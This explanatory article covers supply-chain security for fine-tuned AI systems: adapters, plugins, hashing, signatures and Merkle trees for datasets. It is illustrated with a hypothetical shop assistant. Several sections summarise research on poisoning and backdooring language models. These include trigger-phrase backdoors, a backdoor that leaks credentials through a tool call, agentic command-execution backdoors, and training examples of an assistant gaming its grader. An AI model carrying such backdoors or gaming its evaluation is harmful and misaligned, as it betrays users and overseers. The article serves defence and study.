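# Verifying fine-tuning data and controlling shared adapters and plugins in AI systems

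## What outside parts go into a fine-tuned AI system, and what would it mean to verify them?

A fine-tuned AI system is a general-purpose model that an organisation has trained further, on a smaller set of examples, to do a particular job. The organisation rarely makes every part itself. The original model usually comes from another company, and some of the training examples may come from contractors or public collections. Developers also often add ready-made adapters, which are small files that adjust the model's behaviour, and plugins, which are software that lets the model look things up or take actions. Anyone who makes or handles one of these parts can change how the finished system behaves, by accident or on purpose. Verifying a part means establishing whether it is the file the organisation chose, who made it and how, and whether it is safe to use.

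Engineers call the route from the makers of the parts to the finished product a supply chain. When Google released a tool for signing models in April 2025, it described the chain in three stages: one team trains a large foundation model, another fine-tunes it, and a third builds it into an application. These are usually different teams and sometimes different companies. They pass models along through registries, which are services where people publish and download models, datasets and other components. A model registry is also called a hub. The best known is the Hugging Face Hub, which hosts over 3 million models and 1 million datasets, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. Hugging Face (2026) reported that users increasingly publish their own fine-tuned models and adapters instead of only downloading them.

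### A support assistant and its parts

Suppose an online household appliance shop wants an assistant to answer its customers. It downloads an open model, whose weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does) anyone can copy for free. It fine-tunes the model on 50,000 support dialogues, each a customer's question with a good reply. It then takes an adapter from a registry. The adapter is a small add-on weight file that a stranger trained to improve the model's Spanish. Finally, the shop installs a plugin that lets the assistant look up orders and issue refunds.

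A plugin is a third-party component that gives a model tools or instructions. The term covers agent skills (packages of instructions, often with scripts) and servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Usually, the model writes a structured request, the plugin's software turns it into a call to a service, and the model receives the result.

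Outsiders can affect this assistant at many points. The base model comes with a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model reads), configuration files and sometimes code that runs on loading. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists tokenizers and loading code among the entry points for attacks. Customers wrote half the text in the dialogues, and a contractor wrote some of the replies and labelled the rest. The adapter came from its developer through the registry. The plugin's publisher can still release new versions, and if the plugin runs on the publisher's server, its behaviour can change without any change to the shop's files.

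A fine-tuned AI system also depends on ordinary software. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a reference stack of 48 widely used open-source projects and found that they pull in 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code, which is more than any organization reads.

*Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, by Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, lists eight points of attack on an open model, taken from the standard picture for ordinary software. An attacker can submit an unauthorised change to the source, break into the repository that stores it, or have the model trained from a modified copy. They can also compromise a dependency, the training process, the upload or the model hub, or lead a user to choose a bad model. Researchers have studied compromised training data far more than the other routes.

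That route is called data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The model may simply perform worse, or it may have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A backdoored assistant could pass every test the shop runs and still approve refunds without checks whenever a customer's message contains one odd phrase.

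### What an adapter is made of

A language model consists mostly of large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Each matrix W₀ multiplies a list of incoming numbers x, and the model passes on the result, h = W₀x. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of every matrix, so each customised model is a new file as large as the original. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, this meant a separate 350-gigabyte file for each customer or task.

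Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. They freeze W₀ and train a separate update, ΔW, which they force to be the product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA, so that h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is a small number. A maps the k input numbers to r numbers, and B maps those r numbers to d numbers. B starts as all zeros, so a new adapter has no effect until training changes B.

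A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B have 8 × 4096 = 32,768 entries each, or 65,536 together, which is about 0.4% of the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank times the sum of the two widths. Over a whole model the share can be much lower, because developers often adapt only some of the matrices. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, and the file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions then took 354 gigabytes in total, compared with 35 terabytes for full copies.

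A 35-megabyte adapter is easy to share, and its size doesn't indicate how much it can change a model's behavior. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3 usefully, and nothing in the math limits such small updates to benign changes. An adapter also leaves the base model's file unchanged, so the shop can confirm that its base model is exactly the one it approved and still be running a model that behaves differently. This is why the survey of vulnerabilities treats adapters as a separate risk.

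An adapter works only with the exact base model its developer trained it on. Cesarano and Monperrus write that its behaviour on another version is undefined, and no dependency file records or enforces the match. If the shop fully fine-tunes its model, the Spanish adapter no longer has the base it was made for. If the shop uses LoRA for its own dialogues too, W₀ stays unchanged and the two updates can be added to it, giving W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, but nobody has trained or tested that sum. Developers can also merge an adapter into the base by computing W₀ + BA once and saving the result, which makes the model run faster. If the shop keeps only the merged file, it has no separate adapter to compare with the one on the registry.

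### Hashes and signatures

Engineers identify a file by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file's contents. Changing one letter in one of the 50,000 dialogues changes the fingerprint. With a modern hash function, nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint. So the shop can record the hash on the day it approves the dialogues, compute it again just before training, and compare the two. A single hash for the whole set shows that something changed but not where, so engineers also hash files one by one, or arrange the hashes in a structure called a Merkle tree.

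The comparison is only as reliable as the expected hash. If the shop copies that hash from the registry page that offers the adapter, an intruder who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too.

To sign a file digitally, the publisher uses a secret key to compute a value from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the value, but nobody can produce it without the secret key. According to *Digital Signatures*, from the US standards institute NIST, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the publisher cannot easily disown it later. Newer services such as Sigstore tie a signature to an online identity, so publishers don't have to guard a key for years. A signature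 doesn't cover what happened to the file before it was signed.

### Three claims that come apart

People who call a component "verified" may have any of three claims in mind. Integrity means that the file is the same, bit for bit, as the one someone approved. Provenance means that there is a checkable record of who made it, from what, and by which steps. Safety means that its effects in the system are acceptable. Here is how they separate at the shop:

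| What happened | Same file as approved? | Maker on record? | Effects acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor slipped bad dialogues into the set before the shop approved it | Yes | Yes | No |
| An anonymous account published the Spanish adapter, which works well | Yes | No | Yes |
| An engineer corrected the spelling in forty dialogues after approval and logged the edit | No | Yes | Yes |

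These cases show that each claim can hold while any one of the others fails. The third case is a nuisance, and the second is a risk that happened to turn out well. The first is the harmful one, and hashes and signatures cannot catch it. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from the cyber agencies of eight countries, covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services. On data, NCSC New Zealand states that hash and signature checks compare a file with its source and miss anything that happened before publication.

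Better provenance records offer limited protection against backdoors. An outsider can sometimes rebuild ordinary software from its source code and check that the result is identical. Training does not allow this, because small variations in how the hardware orders and rounds calculations add up over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure give different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that an attacker who controls a legitimate training cluster can produce a backdoored model with a valid record, and that rerunning the training and comparing hashes would not expose it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), which proposes a system for enforcing such records, acknowledges that detecting subtle backdoors may require testing on the specific task.

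*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI, sorts signed statements slightly differently. It has integrity claims, provenance claims, and a third category for any other property, such as a model's benchmark score. All of them take the form of a statement "as attested by identity A". A signed test score proves who reported the score, which is weaker than proving that the model is safe. The shop still has to judge whether the test was any good and whether it resembled the shop's own use. The coalition accepts that a signature does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

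Safety, unlike the other two claims, also depends on the setting. An adapter that makes the model a little too agreeable matters little if the assistant only answers questions, but it costs the shop money once the plugin can issue refunds. The shop therefore cannot judge the safety of each part in isolation. The parts also differ in how well anyone can inspect them. Engineers can read a plugin's code, if they have it. They can also read the dialogues, though the full set would take 833 hours at a minute each. They would learn nothing from reading the 65,536 numbers in each of an adapter's matrices.

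### Who might tamper

What an attacker can do depends largely on their position in the supply chain. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of a framework for protecting software from source to user, groups threats roughly by that position.

An intruder in the registry can replace a file after its publisher uploads it, and can target particular customers. SLSA gives the example of an employee at a code-hosting service who sends a malicious version to one customer and the normal version to everyone else. A publisher's signature exposes the swap if the shop checks it and knows whose signature to expect.

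An attacker who steals a publisher's account can upload packages under a name that people already trust. In the Shai Hulud attacks on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a malicious version of a package searched the machine for passwords and access tokens on installation, then used them to publish infected versions of other packages. If the attacker has the account but not the signing key, the missing signature exposes the fake release. An attacker who gets into the publisher's build system can produce releases with valid signatures. This happened early in 2026 to LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. The legitimate system produced the backdoored release, so the signatures were valid, according to Cesarano and Monperrus.

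An attacker can upload a malicious model without breaking into any system, using only an account and perhaps a name that resembles a famous one. In February 2024, researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on the machines that loaded them. SLSA has no controls against look-alike names or malicious producers, and it describes deciding whom to trust as "a judgement call with no straightforward answer".

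An insider at the organization or one of its suppliers already has permission to make changes. The Coalition for Secure AI wants producers to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. Requiring a second person to approve each change makes tampering harder, unless the two collude.

The data contributor is in the easiest position to tamper with the system. The contractor who writes replies for the shop never touches its servers, and a customer whose chats end up in the training set may not know that the set exists. Whatever they put in is there before the data is first hashed, so every later record is accurate and every signature is valid, even if the data is bad. What a dishonest contributor could achieve depends on how many of the 50,000 dialogues must be bad for an attack to work.

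## How much harm can a few altered fine-tuning examples do?

Experiments since 2025 suggest that the number of bad examples usually matters more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to measure data poisoning by share, which implied that larger datasets were safer because an attacker had to supply more bad examples to reach the same share. For simple backdoors, a few dozen to a few hundred bad examples can be enough, even among 100,000 good ones. In the shop's set of 50,000 dialogues, 250 bad ones would be 0.5%.

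### Count and share

The largest test so far concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word pieces). The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that a backdoored model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

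The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. It counted as a success if it raised perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, by at least 50. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was no harder to backdoor, even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

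Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta that normally refuses harmful requests, and tried to make it comply whenever a request ended with a trigger phrase. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request containing the phrase with a compliant answer. The rest of the training data was ordinary questions with helpful answers, plus harmful requests without the phrase, answered with refusals and equal in number to the poisoned examples. The team varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each setup five times. For a given number of poisoned examples, this hundredfold increase had very little effect on the attack's success rate. The poisoned models still refused harmful requests that lacked the phrase.

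The team also fitted a formula to these results. If n is the size of the whole set and b the number of poisoned examples in it, the success rate is roughly

0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

The shop's 50,000 dialogues fall inside the range they tested, so the formula gives an idea of what a similar backdoor would need there:

| Poisoned examples | Share of 50,000 | Success in a set of 1,000 | Success in a set of 50,000 |
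|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 19% | 8% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 61% | 51% |
| 30 | 0.06% | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 86% | 86% |

At 20 poisoned examples the larger set offers a little protection, and at 50 it offers none.

The other model was GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune over the internet. One backdoor made the model switch to German after a trigger phrase. Its success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Making the model comply with harmful requests took more poisoned examples than it had with Llama, but the amount of clean data again mattered little. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered a lot. In a set of 1,000, a sixteenfold increase cut the number of poisoned examples needed for the German backdoor from 90 to 20.

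The fitted formulas are only rough guides. The one for GPT-3.5-Turbo puts the 80% mark below 40 examples, lower than Souly and colleagues measured, and they warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula.

On these results, buying more good dialogues would do little to protect the shop. Another 50,000 clean ones would halve the share of bad dialogues to 0.25%, but the 250 bad ones would have about the same effect as before. Quality targets in percentages have the same weakness, since a dataset of 50,000 dialogues that is 99% good can hold 500 bad ones. The number of dialogues any one outsider can add is a more useful measure, because a contractor who writes only 2% of the replies has still written 1,000 of them.

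Spot checks are also less likely to find bad dialogues when there are fewer of them. Someone who reads 500 randomly chosen dialogues and recognises every bad one they see has an 8% chance of missing all 250. If only 50 are bad, that chance rises to 60%.

### Harder behaviours need more examples

Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors triggered by fixed phrases, and the behaviours in their pretraining experiments, gibberish and a change of language, were low-stakes. They left open whether more complex behaviour, such as harmful actions by a model with tools, would need more data. About 100 further training examples, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo answered German questions in English, brought the German backdoor's success rate below 30%. This is encouraging, although the researchers knew which behaviour to train against, which a defender usually doesn't.

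A backdoor in a tool-using model is closer to the shop's risk, because the shop's assistant can issue refunds. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to leak the user's credentials through an extra tool call once the system date reached a certain year. Across 161 runs, they used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when they made up nearly half of the data. The backdoor became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, which would be 2% of the shop's dialogues.

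Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share of the dataset. Their evidence about share is weaker than that from the Llama experiments, because they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold. The balance of clean and poisoned examples did clearly affect how often backdoors fired without their trigger, which makes them easier to notice. This almost never happened in 31 of 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, compared with only 7 of 27 trained on mostly poisoned examples. Near the threshold, results also depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss (the usual measure of how well training went), yet their backdoor success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. One harmless trial run is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is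 clean.

Harmful actions seem to need far more poison in pretraining as well. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models to operate a computer by typing commands, and planted a backdoor to make them run an attacker's command. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that had been enough to make a model produce gibberish, their 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. With 200 times as many documents, it did so on 20%. Each result comes from a single run. The backdoor survived several later stages of clean training, so a developer can't count on those stages to remove it.

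The number of poisoned examples is also an imperfect measure of harm because some examples are much stronger than others. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) varied only which examples were poisoned, keeping the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed. Across three backdoors in Llama-3-8B, the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. In one case, with nine poisoned examples among 900 clean ones, random choices averaged 20% and a carefully chosen set reached 80%. A defender who tests a training pipeline with random bad examples will therefore underestimate what a careful attacker can do.

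The same team doubled the clean data and kept the poisoned examples they had chosen. The attack failed completely when the model learned from the whole dataset at every step. When it learned from small batches, as is usual in practice, the attack's success rate still reached 71% in some runs. More clean data may therefore help under some conditions, and at least one attack, in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, did depend on the percentage of the data that was poisoned.

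### The task matters more than the model

An attacker may not need a trigger phrase. In *PoisonForge* (2026), Sun, Suri and colleagues used the task itself as the trigger. They tried to make models insert a chosen item, such as a country or a year, into their answers whenever they did one particular kind of writing. They fine-tuned 12 open models, from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones.

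On the main task, writing a poem from a title, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across all models and versions of the attack. Its success rate exceeded 70% on 11 of the 12 models when each was tested with the version that worked best on it. Qwen-3-8B was the most vulnerable, at 91.5%, and Mistral-7B the least, at 57.1%. Larger models were no safer than smaller ones.

The task made a bigger difference. Average success fell to 22% when the model expanded a short summary into a story, and to 12% when it wrote a story around given facts. Inputs for the three tasks averaged 3, 35 and 56 words, and Sun and colleagues think a longer input leaves the model less room to add something of its own. Success also fell with longer outputs, from 34% for texts of 100 words to 11% for texts of 1,000, when each poisoned example mentioned the item once. Using five mentions per example instead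 of one roughly doubled the success rate. A support assistant is a mixed case because its replies are short but customers' messages and order details can be long, and nobody has measured how often the attack would succeed against one.

Ordinary testing would have missed these attacks. On other tasks, the item appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers on average, and scores on standard benchmarks moved by about one percentage point. Some models also learned a general rule from the poisoned examples, which contained seven different years. These models produced 39 different years on average, most of which were not in the examples. Searching the assistant's answers for the exact words in a known bad example could therefore miss most of the damage.

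In the same benchmark, attack success averaged 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison's effect in a small number of weights. However, they ran LoRA at ten times the learning rate, which may explain some of the gap, because the GPT-3.5-Turbo experiments had shown that an attack needs fewer poisoned examples at a higher rate. LoRA does not protect against poisoning, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* confirms that poisoned data can backdoor an adapter.

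### When clean data helps the attacker

In most of these experiments, adding clean data did little to help the defender. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which adding clean data makes the attack work.

Their main experiment relies on an odd property of language models. If a model with some trait writes data unrelated to that trait, a copy of the model fine-tuned on the data can sometimes pick up the trait. The team told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The answers contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these examples, never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users or for nobody in particular. A copy fine-tuned on the combined data answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned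 Michael, and never when it didn't.

Longer training does not explain this. Training for the same number of steps on only the 5,000 poisoned lists produced no German, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German at most 4% of the time. Google's Gemma-3-4b-it behaved much like Qwen, with a rate of 98.7% at the largest amount of clean data.

Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation. Every poisoned example contains both the task of continuing a list and the name Michael, so the examples don't show which one goes with German. Training tends to make the smallest adjustment that fits, which here means linking German to the task. Ordinary questions don't involve lists of numbers, so the trait never appears. The clean examples contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation for the German.

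They express this in a formula for the fraction L of the trait that appears on ordinary prompts with the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and m the number of clean ones. The value q ranges from 0, when the clean examples have nothing in common with the poisoned task, to 1, when the task is identical. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves it at 3%.

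The experiments broadly fit the formula. When the team replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned lists. Among 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect and 500 began to have one. But the formula can't explain why 50,000 or more poisoned lists gave Gemma the backdoor without any clean data.

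A more worrying test used examples in which an assistant games the criterion for grading its work, under an instruction that asked it only to pass the grading. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers, such as harmful or hostile ones, to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When normal answers under a normal instruction made up 80% of the training set, the rate under the special instruction rose to 15.7%. The rate under the normal instruction stayed at about 4.5%, so a tester who never tried the special instruction would have missed the problem.

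These results conflict less with the Llama experiments than they appear to. Every Llama set already contained as many harmful requests without the trigger as poisoned ones, so the contrast may have been there from the start. Clarke and colleagues mostly used two small language models, LoRA and data they built themselves, and nobody yet knows how often the effect occurs in real datasets.

The shop still has reason to take it seriously. A contractor's bad dialogues would be mixed with tens of thousands of clean ones on the same subjects and in the same format. Even if the shop fine-tunes a trial model on the contractor's batch alone and finds nothing wrong, the batch could still produce a backdoor when the shop trains on the full set, so a trial has to use that full mixture.

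### Harm without an attacker

Bad data can also come from people who mean no harm. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues study "imperfect data curation" alongside deliberate attacks. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, an account of the same research, describes it as bias in how people collect data.

Accurate data can have strange effects if it is narrow enough. Clarke and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on outdated bird names from an 1838 book. The model took on a 19th-century persona even on subjects unrelated to birds. In Clarke and colleagues' version, the training examples gave the old names only to a user called Michael. With 600 such examples, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8% of its answers to Michael. After they added 20,000 examples with names still in use, it did so in 72%, although the model that judged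 the answers was somewhat lenient. In another experiment, training on risky financial advice made a model generally misaligned, even without a trigger.

Wrong labels can spread in a similar way. The team trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then gave it 500 digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the label 7. They then added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. This raised the share of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s that the network read as 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%, though it had never seen those digits with the patch and a wrong label. The researchers planted the patch on purpose, but an honest labeller who makes the same mistake on every item with some visible feature would produce the same pattern.

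Suppose the contractor's dishwasher team worked during a product recall and promised every customer a refund. The dialogues are genuine, and the replies were right at the time. The assistant might still learn to promise a refund whenever a customer mentions a dishwasher, because the dialogues about ovens and fridges don't follow that pattern. The dataset would match its hash, and its provenance record would be accurate. To find the problem, someone at the shop would have to read the dishwasher dialogues or ask the finished assistant about a dishwasher.

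## How can one prove that a dataset has not changed since it was approved?

If a dataset is a single file that nobody sorts, converts or corrects, it is enough to compare its hash from the day of approval with its hash from just before training. Most working datasets do change in these ways, so engineers hash each record separately and then combine the hashes.

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposed using signed hashes to protect training data, training software and the finished model. The three Microsoft researchers adapted a system for authenticating photos, video and audio. They pointed out that a hash either matches or doesn't, whereas statistical detectors miss some poisoned data and raise false alarms.

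### From dialogues to a signed root

A hash function works on bytes, and the same dialogue can be written in bytes in many ways. In JSON, a common text format for structured data, swapping a record's "question" and "answer" fields or adding a space between them changes its hash but not its meaning. The shop therefore puts every record in a canonical form, one agreed way of writing it, before hashing it. *RFC 8785*, a specification by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines such a form for JSON by sorting the field names, removing the spaces between elements, writing numbers in a fixed format (4.50 becomes 4.5) and encoding the text as UTF-8. Lists keep their order, so the turns of a dialogue stay in sequence.

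These rules round numbers to about 16 digits, so the order numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 become identical, and swapping them would not change the hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing such numbers as text. The rules also don't standardize accented letters. An "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two look the same on screen but hash differently, so the shop has to choose one form before approval. It should also train on the canonical text, because otherwise an attacker could alter whatever the conversion discards without changing the hash.

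Next, the shop hashes each record, which must contain everything that affects training, including the labels. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small network to recognise vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings. Changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car" made the network classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The training set contained about 182 trucks, so 48 was about a quarter of them. A test of overall accuracy would have missed this change, but a hash that covered the labels would have exposed it. Dahme hashes each recording's identifier, label and files together. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also includes the source, the licence and a hash describing the preprocessing. For the shop, the source would be the contractor or employee who wrote the reply.

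The shop then combines the record hashes in a Merkle tree. A program joins them in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash, the root, is left. With four records, d1 to d4, the tree looks like this, where H is the hash function and || means "joined to":

```
                     root = H(1 || h12 || h34)
                    /                         \
       h12 = H(1 || h1 || h2)        h34 = H(1 || h3 || h4)
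          /            \                /            \
  H(0 || d1)=h1  H(0 || d2)=h2  H(0 || d3)=h3  H(0 || d4)=h4
```

Changing d3 changes h3, h34 and the root. The 0 marks a record and the 1 marks a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair as a record. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines this construction for public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

The tree also lets the shop prove that one record belongs to the set without showing the others. To prove that d3 belongs, the shop hands over d3, h4 and h12. The recipient hashes d3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the signed root.

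Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to such a proof. A proof for one of the shop's 50,000 dialogues takes 16 hashes, because 50,000 lies between 2¹⁵ (32,768) and 2¹⁶ (65,536). The last few hundred records may need slightly fewer. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32-byte hashes, so a 16-hash proof is 16 × 32 = 512 bytes. The contractor could use it to confirm that a reply went into the approved set exactly as written, without seeing any other customer's chat. If the shop later adds 2,000 dialogues at the end, it can prove that the first 50,000 are unchanged with at most 17 hashes.

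For the shop's own checks, a signed list of all 50,000 hashes would work as well as a Merkle tree and take only 1.6 megabytes. Ali and Cassioli (2026) concede that the same is true of their more elaborate tree in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*. A tree is mainly useful when outsiders need short proofs or when its root hash has to be stored where there is very little space.

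The person who approves the dataset signs a manifest, a small file containing the root of the dataset's hash tree, the number of records, the hash function and the rules for building the tree. Without those rules, two correct programs can get different roots from the same data. For example, when a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, Ali and Cassioli pair the last one with itself, while Laurie and colleagues divide the list differently. The signature stops an intruder from replacing the data and the root together, as long as the organization checks whose signature it is. Dahme recommends signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge, because the records may matter for a decade or more.

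A signature alone doesn't show that the manifest is the latest one or that nobody has removed an earlier one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with US, British and New Zealand agencies, recommends an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but not change old ones. Stokes and colleagues also use one, partly because it preserves the order of publication without relying on the signer's clock. Ali and Cassioli use a public blockchain, where anyone can register a root, so a recipient must find out elsewhere which account belongs to the dataset's owner. For the shop, a log run by staff who cannot edit the dialogues would probably be enough.

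Finally, the shop recomputes the root before training. Dahme's program does this before it loads any data and stops if the roots differ. The agencies advise abandoning the training run if the check fails, then auditing the whole database. The check has to cover the bytes that the training program reads. If a script checks the files an hour before the training program opens them, an intruder has that hour to change them. It is safer to hash each record as the program loads it and to start training only once the root matches.

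When the root hashes differ, finding the changed records requires the original record hashes or a good copy of the data. Ali and Cassioli describe a company that has already trained a model on a partner's altered dataset. If only two labels are wrong, a small retraining may be enough, while thousands of wrong labels would call for a full incident response. Their tree hashes every cell of a table separately, and in their tests it located the changed cell each time a single cell was altered. On files smaller than two megabytes, it took 4 to 30 times as long to build as a tree with one hash per row, but still less than a second.

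### Sorting, shuffling, streaming and links

Many changes that alter a file's hash are harmless, such as sorting the dialogues by date, compressing the file or converting it to another format. Hashing canonical records instead of the file prevents the last two from changing the hash, provided that the conversion loses no data.

Ali and Cassioli include the row number in each hash, so when they deleted one row from a table of 20, their program reported between 11 and 15 changed rows, depending on the column. The shop can avoid this by giving every dialogue a permanent identifier and sorting by identifier before it builds the tree. A deletion then shows up as one missing record, and the order of the file no longer affects the root.

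But an attacker can exploit the order in which a model sees its examples, according to *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* from C2PA, the standards body for Content Credentials (signed records of where a file came from). A root that ignores order cannot reveal such an attack. Training programs normally reshuffle the data on every pass, using a number called a random seed to generate the new order. *OVIG* (2026) records the seeds and the data ordering so that others can reconstruct each batch, but these records alone do not prove that the training run followed them.

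Some datasets are too large to check in advance, so the training program receives them as a stream. Stokes and colleagues suggest hashing each minibatch, the small group of examples that a model learns from in one step. A hash of 64 examples can't be used to check a group of 32, so engineers would need a separate set of hashes for each batch size they might try. Hashing each record separately works with any batch size.

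However, matching each arriving dialogue against the approved list shows only that it belongs there, not that every dialogue arrives, or arrives only once. Someone who controls the stream could drop every dialogue in which an employee refuses a refund, without changing the text of any dialogue. The program therefore has to mark each dialogue off the list as it arrives.

Links are a more serious problem, because the approved file can stay the same while the training data changes. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) found that many popular datasets contained addresses on expired domains, which anyone could buy and fill with other images. This is called split-view poisoning, because the curator and the later user see different data. According to the Australian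 Cyber Security Centre, buying enough domains for an effective attack costs about $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for one dataset of 700 million images.

The agencies propose that curators publish a hash of the content behind every link and that users discard whatever doesn't match. Users would then also discard images that a website has only resized. If the shop's dialogues link to product manuals that its training program downloads, the shop would do better to save the manuals on the day of approval and hash them with the rest of the dataset.

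### Approximate fingerprints

Sometimes a team wants to know whether two datasets overlap, not whether they are identical. For example, a supplier might announce that one of its public datasets was poisoned, and the team might want to know which of its older models were trained on similar data, even though it no longer has the training data. An ordinary hash can't detect overlap, because changing one comma produces an unrelated value.

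*Datasig*, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, addresses this problem by computing a fingerprint of the dataset. It hashes every item and then applies a technique called MinHash. In its basic form, MinHash runs all the item hashes through another hash function and keeps only the smallest result. It repeats this with other functions, and the smallest values from each make up the fingerprint. Datasig's experiments used 400 functions.

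To compare two datasets, one counts the positions where their fingerprints agree. Under any one function, each item in the combined datasets is equally likely to produce the smallest value, and the two fingerprints agree at that position only if the item is in both. The share of matching positions therefore estimates

similarity = (items in both datasets) / (items in either dataset)

With 400 positions, the estimate is usually within five percentage points of the true figure. Trail of Bits tested the tool on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Comparing the full training set with half of it gave an estimate of 52.5%, when the true figure is 50%.

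The price of this compactness is that small changes can disappear. Identical datasets always have identical fingerprints, so any mismatch proves a difference, but a perfect match proves much less. The formula gives these chances for the shop's 50,000 dialogues if someone replaces a few at random:

| Dialogues replaced | True similarity | Chance that the fingerprint stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.96% | 85% |
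| 50 | 99.8% | 45% |
| 250 | 99.0% | 2% |

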